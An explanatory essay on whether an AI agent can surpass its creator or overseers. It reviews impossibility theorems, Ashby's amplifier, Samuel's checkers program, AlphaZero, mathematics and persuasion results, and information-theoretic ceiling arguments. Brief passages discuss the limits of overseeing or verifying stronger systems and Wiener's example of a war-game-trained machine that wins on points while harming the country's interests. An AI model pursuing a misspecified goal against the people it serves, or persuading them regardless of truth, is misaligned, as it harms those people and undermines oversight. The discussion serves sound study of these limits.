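# Can an agent be more capable than its creator or its overseers? What the formal impossibility results show

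## What a theorem setting a ceiling would have to say

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information and acts on it, such as a chess engine, a spam filter, or a language model that writes code. People build agents, increasingly with help from other programs. Some people believe that logic or mathematics already rules out an agent becoming more capable than whoever built it or whoever checks its work.

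A belief like that needs a theorem behind it, and the theorem needs definitions. The creator is the person, group or program that designs, trains or writes the agent. The overseer is whoever judges the agent's outputs, during training or afterwards. One person can play both parts, but a company may well hire overseers who could never have built the thing they are grading. Capability is how well an agent performs on a stated set of tasks under stated limits of time and computation. If cap(X) stands for the capability of X on one fixed set of tasks, then a ceiling theorem is a proof of one of these two statements:

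- For every creator C and every agent A that C can produce, cap(A) ≤ cap(C).
- For every overseer O and every agent A that O can train, cap(A) ≤ cap(O).

The theorem would have to compare the agent with its creator or overseers on a fixed set of tasks. A pocket calculator is better than its designers at long division and worse at nearly everything else, so the question of which is "more capable" has no answer until the tasks are specified.

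### Four claims that sound alike

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse four claims: that a creator cannot produce a better agent, that an overseer cannot train one, that nobody can certify that an agent is better, and that nobody can predict what a better agent will do. (To certify something is to establish it by proof, or by a procedure that never errs.) Only the first two would set a ceiling on how capable an agent can be. The other two concern what people can find out about an agent, and an agent can be better without anyone being able to know it.

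Suppose a woman has one try at a safe whose three-digit code she does not know. She writes a thousand programs, each of which enters a different code. One of them opens the safe on the first attempt every time, which she cannot do. She has produced an agent that outperforms her on this task, though she cannot certify which one it is until somebody tries the safe. The example is trivial, but it still contradicts the ceiling claim. People can also build an agent without being able to predict what it will do. The author of a strong chess program usually cannot foresee its moves, since that would let her play as well as the program does.

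Some published results on prediction presuppose that the ceiling claim is false. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, discuss a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superhuman system. The proof works by contradiction and, as they point out, depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. It is a weak argument for a ceiling, because the theorem applies only to agents above human level. Similarly, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) contains a theorem that for any checker there is some truth the checker cannot verify, but it explicitly warns that this does not stop AI systems from proving things currently unknown to humanity.

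Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is also the nearest thing to a catalogue of the field. It covers more than forty results and conjectures, which the authors sort by mechanism:

- deduction, where the limits of proof get in the way;
- indistinguishability, where different causes would produce the same data;
- induction, where a finite stock of experience fits too many hypotheses;
- tradeoffs, where no option is best on every criterion, as in Arrow's theorem about voting;
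- intractability, where an answer exists but costs too much to reach.

No result in the survey's catalogue sets a ceiling on how capable an agent can be relative to its creator. This is only weak evidence that no such theorem exists, since the survey dates from 2021 and leaves out results judged too narrow. But its aim was to find limits on superintelligence, so a general proof that people cannot build one would probably have been included. The survey concludes only that the results from deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety, and that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

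### What one counterexample does

The ceiling claim covers every creator and every agent, so one counterexample refutes it. Chess programs that beat the people who wrote them are counterexamples if the task is chess. The unrestricted claim is therefore false, and no proof of it can be sound.

It can still be true that cap(A) ≤ cap(C) whenever C and A satisfy some premise P. P must fail for the chess programs, since they play better than their creators. For a simple case where the ceiling holds, suppose that an agent answers every question by looking up what its creator answered. If speed does not count, the agent scores exactly what its creator scores. This theorem is valid, but it does not apply to a chess engine, which works out moves that its author never considered. Any proposed ceiling theorem can be assessed by finding P and asking whether real creators and real agents satisfy it. The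 result that comes closest to the general claim, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), assumes that the creator knows the agent's code and knows that the agent is truthful.

A defender of the ceiling can restate the claim for a wider set of tasks, such as everything people do for a living, so that chess alone is no longer a counterexample. This is fair, but the defender must then explain why a limit that does not hold for a single task should hold for the whole set.

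### Five questions for any proposed proof

Five questions bring out the premise in most cases.

1. How does the proof measure capability?
2. Which inputs does it shut out? An agent that can run experiments, play games or read books has sources other than its creator.
3. What must the creator know about the agent?
4. Does the claim cover all tasks, or only the worst case, meaning the hardest possible input?
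5. Do both sides have equal time and computation?

Questions about measurement and the worst case often have to be asked together. The main theorem of *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is that an AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoning system. Much depends on what "human-level reasoning" means. In the paper's motivating example, a system struggles on particular chess positions that most human players can solve provably and without much difficulty, so it is arguably not human-level, however good it is elsewhere. By that standard, a machine could outdo everyone on almost every problem people actually meet and still not count as human-level. The theorem may be correct, but it does not set a ceiling on average performance.

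A ceiling theorem would have to compare the creator and her program over equal time, because with unlimited time the ceiling claim is trivially true. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Alan Turing's observation that a disciplined man with "paper, pencil, and rubber" is in effect a universal machine, that is, one that can run any program. A creator who has the text of her program and unlimited time and paper can therefore carry it out by hand and give every answer it gives. The claim fails when both have the same amount of time. At one step a second, a billion steps would take her about 32 years without sleep, while an ordinary processor finishes them in seconds.

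### The borrowed theorems

Most arguments for a ceiling rely on a few results from logic and the theory of computation, all much older than modern AI.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. A simple one has one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule: from "n is even", conclude "n + 2 is even". The proof that 6 is even takes four lines, and a program can check each line just by matching symbols. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

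A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. The function that tells whether a number is prime is computable, because a program can try every smaller number above 1 as a divisor. The definition doesn't limit how long the program may take. The best move in any chess position is also computable, because under rules that force every game to end there are only finitely many continuations to check, though no computer could finish the search.

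The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. It is widely held but is not a theorem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, extends it to anything a physical system could calculate, and concludes that no intelligent machine will compute what Turing machines cannot. He applies the same limit to people, even with unlimited time and machines to help them. If creator and creation share this limit, it gives no reason to rank one below the other.

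The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell, from the text of any program and its input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is trivial for a program that prints "hello" and then ends. It is much harder for a program that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops when it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. That program will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have not settled the conjecture in over two and a half centuries.

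Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church showed that no general method exists. If a program H could always determine whether a program halts on a given input, one could write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When given its own text, D would halt exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

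Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. No program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that holds for some programs and not others. For example, given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I with the output switched off and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly if T halts on I, so a program that could always tell whether another prints 7 would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program's text contains the word "if", which can be checked by reading the text.

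Rice's theorem rules out only tests that must work for all programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no test can tell, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment. They also point out that one can build models that provably meet the standard by assembling them from operations already proven to be aligned. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This conclusion is about recognizing such machines, and it assumes that they could arrive. Fox doubts it because, on his analysis, Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as intelligence. The theorem does not apply to a finite exam with a time limit, because the examiner can run the program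 until the time is up.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express the statement "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1", because proofs can be coded as numbers. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove this statement.

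The proof constructs a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system is consistent, it does not prove G. The system can prove this implication, so if it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem is narrower than people often think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, it concerns only what a system can derive from its own axioms, and for many systems a conclusive argument for consistency is possible by other means. Ordinary set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

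### Impossible, or only hard

Some respectable scepticism about AI doesn't depend on any claim of impossibility. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

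Thorstad disputes the growth rate. Even exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Nick Bostrom, a leading defender of the hypothesis, models much faster growth, with the first doubling after 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase just before month 18, and an infinite value at month 18. Thorstad holds that claims this strong need correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, he reports, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and only a huge increase in spending kept chips improving on schedule. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set physical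 limits. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

It is debatable how much this proves about growth. Comparisons of computing power with performance depend heavily on the choice of measure, and newer measurements could strengthen or weaken most of the case. But none of it is an argument for a ceiling, and Thorstad does not offer it as one. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and writes that his reasons do not imply that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible. He also allows that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and an advance of that size would be enough to refute a ceiling theorem.

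Suppose a creator with capability 1 builds a successor with capability 1.5, which builds one with 1.75, and so on, each gain half the size of the one before. Capability never reaches 2, so Thorstad is right that there is no explosion, but every successor is still more capable than the agent that built it.

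## Machines that outplay their designers

The oldest argument that a machine can't surpass its designer is that it can do only what the designer put into it. Ada Lovelace made an early version of this argument in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People still use the argument. An essay in The American Scholar uses her phrase as a heading and argues that computers can't think, and that their value lies in storing human thoughts in a form a machine can execute.

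In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what his own instructions would lead to. People who think this is impossible wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. For example, a programmer can order a machine to multiply 48,317 by 90,266 without knowing the product. Turing also proposed building a machine that learns, and he expected its teacher to have little idea of what went on inside it.

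The objection combines two claims. The first, that everything a machine does follows from its program and the input it receives while running, is true. The second, that the designer must therefore be able to do the task as well as the machine, doesn't follow, and the multiplication example already contradicts it. A defender can answer that arithmetic is drudgery, and that the designer's judgement still sets the limit on tasks that need judgement. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to refute this version of the objection.

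### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he imagines a critic who argues that a selecting device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can't do more than its designer can. Ashby finds this plausible enough to need a careful answer, and he begins with an analogy to physical work. Medieval engineers knew that levers, cogs and pulleys never give out more work than a man puts in, and they might have concluded that no machine would ever amplify a man's power. But a stoker keeps every wheel in a factory turning by shovelling coal into a furnace. This breaks no law of physics, because the burning coal releases far more energy than he spends lifting it.

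Ashby wanted to use the same two stages for intelligence, which he regarded as selection. New ideas are easy to produce. He calculated that if the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as binary code, they spell out any given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write down a true trigonometric identity, but will just as readily write a false one. A mathematician writes fewer equations and throws out the false ones.

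He measures selection in bits. A choice between two options is one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only Brown and Green makes a one-bit selection by choosing Green. A secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. The one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber, because the secretary selected him from a much larger set.

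This answers the critic on his own terms, since the caller's small choice didn't limit the size of the choice that followed. It is less convincing as an account of intelligence, because looking up a number is easy however thick the directory is, and bits measure the number of alternatives, not how hard they are to tell apart. The secretary also relies on a directory that somebody else compiled, much as the stoker relies on coal. But the example does show that we should look for the extra selection in something other than the designer.

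Ashby then gives a design that couples a system that has to change, such as an economy, to a tester with a supply of random variation. The economy should meet a set of conditions, and Ashby's are fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The tester keeps forcing random changes on the economy until it meets these conditions.

His theorem is that if the sequence of states settles down, the state it settles on is a solution. This is because the tester keeps changing in any state that isn't a solution, so the whole system can't be at rest there. For example, suppose a man flips switches at random in a dark house and stops only when a light comes on. If he has stopped, a light must be on. He doesn't need to know how the house is wired, but he must be able to tell light from dark. The theorem doesn't guarantee that he will ever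 stop, since the bulb may be dead.

Ashby had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. Its four interacting units each had a needle, and the machine changed its own internal connections until all four needles rested at the centre. He supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and left the machine to find one that worked, without foreseeing which it would be.

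Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on early computers, objected to the random numbers at the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings in New York on feedback in machines and living things. He argued that random noise adds no information to a machine, so it can't account for any improvement on the design. Ashby replied that feedback from results selects among the random numbers. Bigelow was right that noise itself adds no information. The molecules in the air, for example, spell out every short equation, true or false, without indicating which are true. But Ashby's reply meets the objection, because the tester keeps or discards noise according to what happens in the world, which is information the designer may not have had. Ashby drew the same conclusion in a paper that year on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. As the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence,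 Creativity, and Genius* summarises it, the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

The design may still be useless if the search takes too long, and half of Ashby's 1956 paper is about this problem. A policy with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100 to the power 1,000 combinations. Testing one a second would take more than 10 to the power 1,992 years, and testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10 to the power 1,980. If each component can be chosen separately, however, there are only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 settings to test, which takes a little over a day at one a second. Similarly, a burglar may need a thousand tries to open a safe with a three-digit code, but at most thirty if the lock clicks at each correct digit.

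Most real problems fall between the two extremes, and Ashby gives several reasons to think they are often nearer the easy end. One can search a model instead of the thing itself, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. Small changes usually have small effects, so a few samples show which direction to search. Past experience rules out whole regions. At best, each test halves the remaining possibilities, so about 6,600 yes-or-no answers would pick one combination out of the 100 to the power 1,000. Ashby claims only that the method might work. He also warns that chess could be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position, and few natural systems behave like that.

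### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that could clearly beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though it was clumsy in endgames. Wiener allowed that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine did, but said they might understand it too late to intervene.

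The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, disagreed. In his reply in *Science* that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

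Samuel's reply is compatible with his claim a year earlier that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the author of its program. The reply is about whose purposes a machine serves, and the earlier claim is about how well it plays. His own program illustrates the difference. Samuel (1959) explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he told the program to count an advantage in pieces as good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and training would only have made it better at losing them. Samuel chose the goal, but his skill at checkers did not limit how well the program learned to pursue it.

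Samuel kept to his side of the dispute for two decades. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears of automation "almost paranoid" and complained of people who blame the computer for man's failings. He also wrote that machines were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to man, and would soon take over more. So one of the best-known defenders of "nothing comes out" did not think it limited how capable machines could become.

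In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asked, as a question about religion, whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature. The Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* both describe such a game, between God and the Devil. An all-knowing player could not lose one, because he would find chess as trivial as people find noughts and crosses. This is a small ceiling theorem, which says that if the creator already plays perfectly, nothing she builds can play better. It applies to people at noughts and crosses, which anyone can play perfectly, but not at chess, which nobody does.

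### The record in games

Samuel's program chose a move by looking ahead, normally at least three moves. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. In one form of learning, it stored the positions it met with the scores it had worked out for them. When a stored position turned up at the end of a later search, its score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With repetition, the effective distance could keep growing.

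Samuel gave the program the rules, a preference for quick wins over slow ones, and an incomplete list of features that he thought might matter. He did not specify how much each feature should count or, for most of them, whether it was good or bad. He refused to add standard openings or other expert knowledge, and he did not correct the program's play himself. Corrections came from later positions in the search, and the rules defined winning. He reports that the program learned to outplay him in eight or ten hours of machine time, and American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* also says that it began beating him quite early.

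Samuel's program never became a great player. In 1962 it won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later wrote a far stronger checkers program, analyses the game in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey had no tournament results to support IBM's description, and he turned a drawn position into a lost one with an elementary mistake. The program then made a terrible mistake, which Nealey failed to exploit. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship played four games each against the program and won all eight. Its success against Samuel, who was not a champion either, is still a counterexample to the ceiling claim, because that claim is about creators.

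DeepMind's program AlphaZero, described by David Silver and colleagues in *Science* in 2018, went much further with less help. They gave it the rules of a game but no human games to study. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search guided by the network examined possible continuations and chose better moves than the network alone would have. The program played both sides of each game this way until it ended in a win, a draw or a loss. Training then adjusted the network so that its outputs were closer to the moves the search had chosen and the actual result, and the improved network guided the next games.

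In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. The rules determined who won each training game, and a search used those results to work out which moves were better, so correcting AlphaZero's play did not depend on its designers' opinions about good chess.

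### Mathematics and persuasion

Samuel chose checkers partly because games have exact rules and quick results. He remarked that many problems of economic importance lack definite rules. Mathematics is a natural next case because an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

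The problem-setters supplied the answer key used as the standard here, and they made mistakes. Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The result is strong evidence that a system can surpass the people who built it, few of whom could solve research problems across so many branches of mathematics. It is weaker evidence that a system can surpass the problem-setters, because each of them knew the answer to their own problem, even if they would have struggled with the other forty-two.

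A new theorem can't be checked against a known answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts can't yet be taken as the number of theorems proved. Where a checked proof exists, the correction comes from the rules of logic, and the proof counts even if nobody at OpenAI could have found it.

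In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The people being persuaded supplied the score, and they didn't need to be persuasive themselves to do so. This matters for the ceiling claim because it extends the argument beyond games and proofs to a task that has no rulebook, where nobody can specify a good performance in advance. The experts in the comparison did not build the systems, so concluding that the systems are more persuasive than their creators requires the safe assumption that the engineers are not better debaters than the champions. The result also concerns only persuasion, so a persuasive argument for a false conclusion would score just as well as one for a true conclusion.

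### Narrow skills, speed and the size of the creator

The early programs had narrow skills. Samuel's could only play checkers, and although the AlphaZero method worked for chess, Go and shogi, DeepMind trained a separate network for each. A sceptic could therefore accept all of these results and still argue that a creator's ability limits what a machine can do across a wider set of tasks, but would need to give a reason. The order in which machines have overtaken people suggests a different explanation for the narrowness. Machines overtook people first in games, where corrections were exact and easy to obtain. Mathematics came later, and so did persuasion, where each score requires a human audience. If this pattern holds, machines lag on the remaining tasks because good feedback is scarce, and the creator's own ability has little to do with it. A few cases can't establish this explanation,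 but they fit it better than they fit a limit set by the creator's ability. Wiener expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, and that this level would keep moving upwards.

Even if machines win only because they are faster, that does not support the ceiling, because capability is performance under a time limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes how well something thinks from how quickly and how broadly it thinks. Wiener himself thought that a machine could outdo people at a task through speed and precision without surpassing their intelligence.

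Speed alone probably doesn't explain the results either. The computer that ran Samuel's program in the rematch with Nealey could do about as much arithmetic in a minute as a man with an adding machine could do in a year. Nealey, who played by postcard and took about three minutes a move, still won. In Ashby's calculation, a hopeless search remains so even when it runs a trillion times faster. A better idea of where to search does help. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second in its match with Stockfish, which examined about 60 million. This comparison makes AlphaZero look somewhat more efficient than it was, because it did far more arithmetic on each position and ran on powerful hardware. But Stockfish examined a thousand times as many positions and still lost, so AlphaZero's advantage must have come partly from which positions it examined and how it judged them.

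A single person is a fair comparison for Samuel's program, which he wrote in his spare time and which beat him. It is a less fair comparison for AlphaZero, which drew on decades of work by many people. If the creator is that whole group, AlphaZero should be compared with the group playing together, but combining weaker players does not reliably produce a strong one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, which a large community of programmers had built and which was already far stronger than any human player.

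The complaint is stronger in mathematics. As a group, the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems and solutions could presumably solve nearly all the problems, so a perfect score would only match them. Proofs of open problems are better evidence against a ceiling for the field as a whole, because the field had not found them. A defender of the ceiling can still say that mathematicians would have found these proofs with the same effort, and nobody can test this. But the defender can't count the new system among the field's own resources. If it counted, the field could do whatever the machine does, and the claim that no creation can surpass its creators would be true only by definition.

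### How a loser can tell

These comparisons all depend on people being able to recognise play, proofs or persuasion better than their own, which may seem impossible. A chess player can't predict a stronger opponent's moves, just as the author of a strong chess program can't predict the program's. If the player could reliably tell a brilliant move from a bad one at sight, she would be much stronger.

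She only needs to know the rules, so that she can tell when she has lost, and to be able to count. If the two players were equally good, each decisive game would be a coin toss, and her chance of losing twenty in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty straight losses are therefore excellent evidence that her opponent is better, even if she has no idea why. She can also predict with some confidence that she will lose the next game, although she can't say how. Similarly, anyone who keeps a diary of wet and dry days can find out which of two weather forecasters is more accurate without being able to forecast at all.

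Nealey tried to judge the play as well as the result. After the rematch he said that the machine could find an extraordinary move that a gifted man might never find. He had also praised it for a perfect ending in the 1962 game, but Schaeffer found a terrible mistake in that game. Nealey's opinion of the moves was unreliable, unlike the scores, which were one win for the program in the first encounter, and one win for Nealey and five draws in the second.

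Judging a machine by outcomes works only when the outcomes arrive soon enough to count and measure what people care about. A forecast of the climate in 2100, for example, can't be checked for decades. Wiener worried more about whether the outcomes measure the right thing. He pointed out that nobody can train a machine for nuclear war on actual nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may learn to win on points even when the country would not survive. Beating generals in practice would show that the machine was better than they were at the game, but not that it was better at serving the country's interests.

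## Arguments from the conservation of information

Samuel claimed that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. A modern version of this claim appeals to information theory. Its premise is that processing can't create information. All the information in an agent must then have come from its creator, so the agent can't contain more information than its creator and, supposedly, can't be more capable.

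*Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, a 2019 Mind Matters article by the electrical engineer Eric Holloway, makes an argument of this kind. Holloway cites a theorem that processing a dataset can only reduce the information in it. Since AI is a form of processing, he reasons, an AI system needs more data to improve. Computers can process data only so fast, and chip makers are running out of room to shrink transistors, so he concludes that unlimited self-improving AI is impossible. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't limit an AI to its creator's level, because he allows a system to improve as it takes in more data, and its creator need not have seen that data. But the theorem is sound, and it can be used to get much closer to establishing such a limit than he does.

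### What processing can't add

Holloway relies on the data processing inequality. The mutual information of two quantities X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits that learning one reveals about the other. If X is a random whole number from 1 to 8, learning X itself is worth three bits, and learning only whether it is odd or even is worth one. The inequality is that if X affects Z only through Y, then

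I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

If someone hears only whether a number is odd or even, the result of any calculation she does with that answer will contain at most one bit of information about the number. Suppose X is the number, Y is the answer she hears, and Z is her result. Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone, because X affects Z only through Y. They also contain at least as much as Z alone, so Z can't contain more information about X than Y does.

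In a ceiling argument, X is the world, Y is what the creator knows about it, and Z is the agent she builds. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the inequality to groups of AI agents that all write reports from the same evidence. However many reports they write, the reports contain no more information about the facts than the evidence did. The paper also cites a stronger result, which the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. For any decision, someone who sees the evidence can do at least as well as someone who sees only the reports.

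Blackwell's result comes close to proving that an agent can't outperform its creator. If the agent has only its creator's evidence, the creator can match it at every decision, provided she makes the best possible use of that evidence. No real creator does, so an agent with the same evidence can still do better, just as one detective can solve a murder that a colleague with the same file could not.

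*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) quantifies this gap with a search problem. Suppose that one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a coin. The contents of the boxes determine the coin's location, which is ten bits of information. A searcher with time to open 512 boxes learns 5.5 bits on average. Half the time she finds the coin and learns all ten bits, and half the time she learns only that it is in one of the other 512 boxes, which is one bit. A searcher with time to open every box always learns ten bits. The data processing inequality limits both searchers to ten bits, so it can't explain why one learns more.

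The ceiling argument also holds only if the agent's sole source of information is its creator. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training process "information-closed" if it depends on the world only through the data it started with. Adding a program that checks answers, or an environment in which the agent can act, opens the process, so the agent can learn things its creator never knew.

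### Complexity and capability

Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea behind the data processing inequality from random quantities to single objects, such as the text of a program. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because listing the tosses is the shortest way to describe it. The choice of programming language changes these values by at most a constant.

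If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. The reason is that one can always produce f(x) by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a few instructions to pass the result of one to the other. If the creator is a program and x is everything it has ever taken in, the agent it outputs can be only slightly more complex than the two together.

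This argument establishes a valid ceiling on complexity, but it doesn't establish one on capability, because more capable agents don't always have to be more complex. A simple program can play perfect chess, and the record of coin tosses can't do anything despite its enormous complexity.

### Perfect chess in a few lines

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, explains in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) how a machine could in principle play perfectly. The machine follows three steps to find the value of a position for the player whose turn it is.

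1. If the game is over, return 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
2. Otherwise try each legal move, find the value of the new position for the opponent by these same steps, and reverse its sign.
3. Return the highest number found.

The machine then plays the move that gave the highest number. Nobody could beat this program over two games, one with each colour, because it would always win from a won position and never lose from a drawn one. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026), a few hundred bytes are enough to encode the rules of chess. With the three steps added, the program would fit on a page, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

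It would take too long to run. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves on each side has about 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. His figures actually give about 10^106 years.

The program could save time by remembering the value of each position, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same one. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^43 positions. Even a machine that evaluated 10^18 positions a second, a trillion times as fast as his, would need about 3 × 10^17 years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

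A beginner who has just learned the rules could write this program. She and the world champion both have all the information that perfect chess requires, but neither plays perfectly because they lack the computation. When one player beats another and both know the rules, the winner's advantage can't be more information about chess in Shannon's or Kolmogorov's sense.

AlphaZero is a more practical example. Its network contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers, but by Kolmogorov's measure it holds hardly more information than the rules and the short training program that produced it. Finzi and colleagues think this is the wrong measure of what a learner gains, because it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they propose another.

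### Information for an observer with limited time

The new measure is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It starts from a description of data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second part is the actual data, encoded using these probabilities, which takes log(1/P) bits if the program gave the data probability P. A better program makes the second part shorter, but may itself be longer.

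Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these they pick the one with the smallest expected total,

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program. That length is the epiplexity of the data, and it measures how much structure an observer with time T can find in them. The other term, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random. Coin tosses have a great deal of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The string 010101... has little of either.

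On this measure, computation can create information. Most of modern cryptography assumes, though nobody has proved, that some programs can stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. In Shannon's theory the long string contains no more information than the seed, but for any observer limited to fast programs it contains almost as many bits as it has digits.

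Those bits are only noise, so Finzi and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether computation can create structure. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With one rule, the models soon predicted perfectly because there was little to learn. With another, they made no progress. With a third, they improved slowly throughout training, and this rule produced by far the most epiplexity, even though eight bits are enough to specify any of the three rules.

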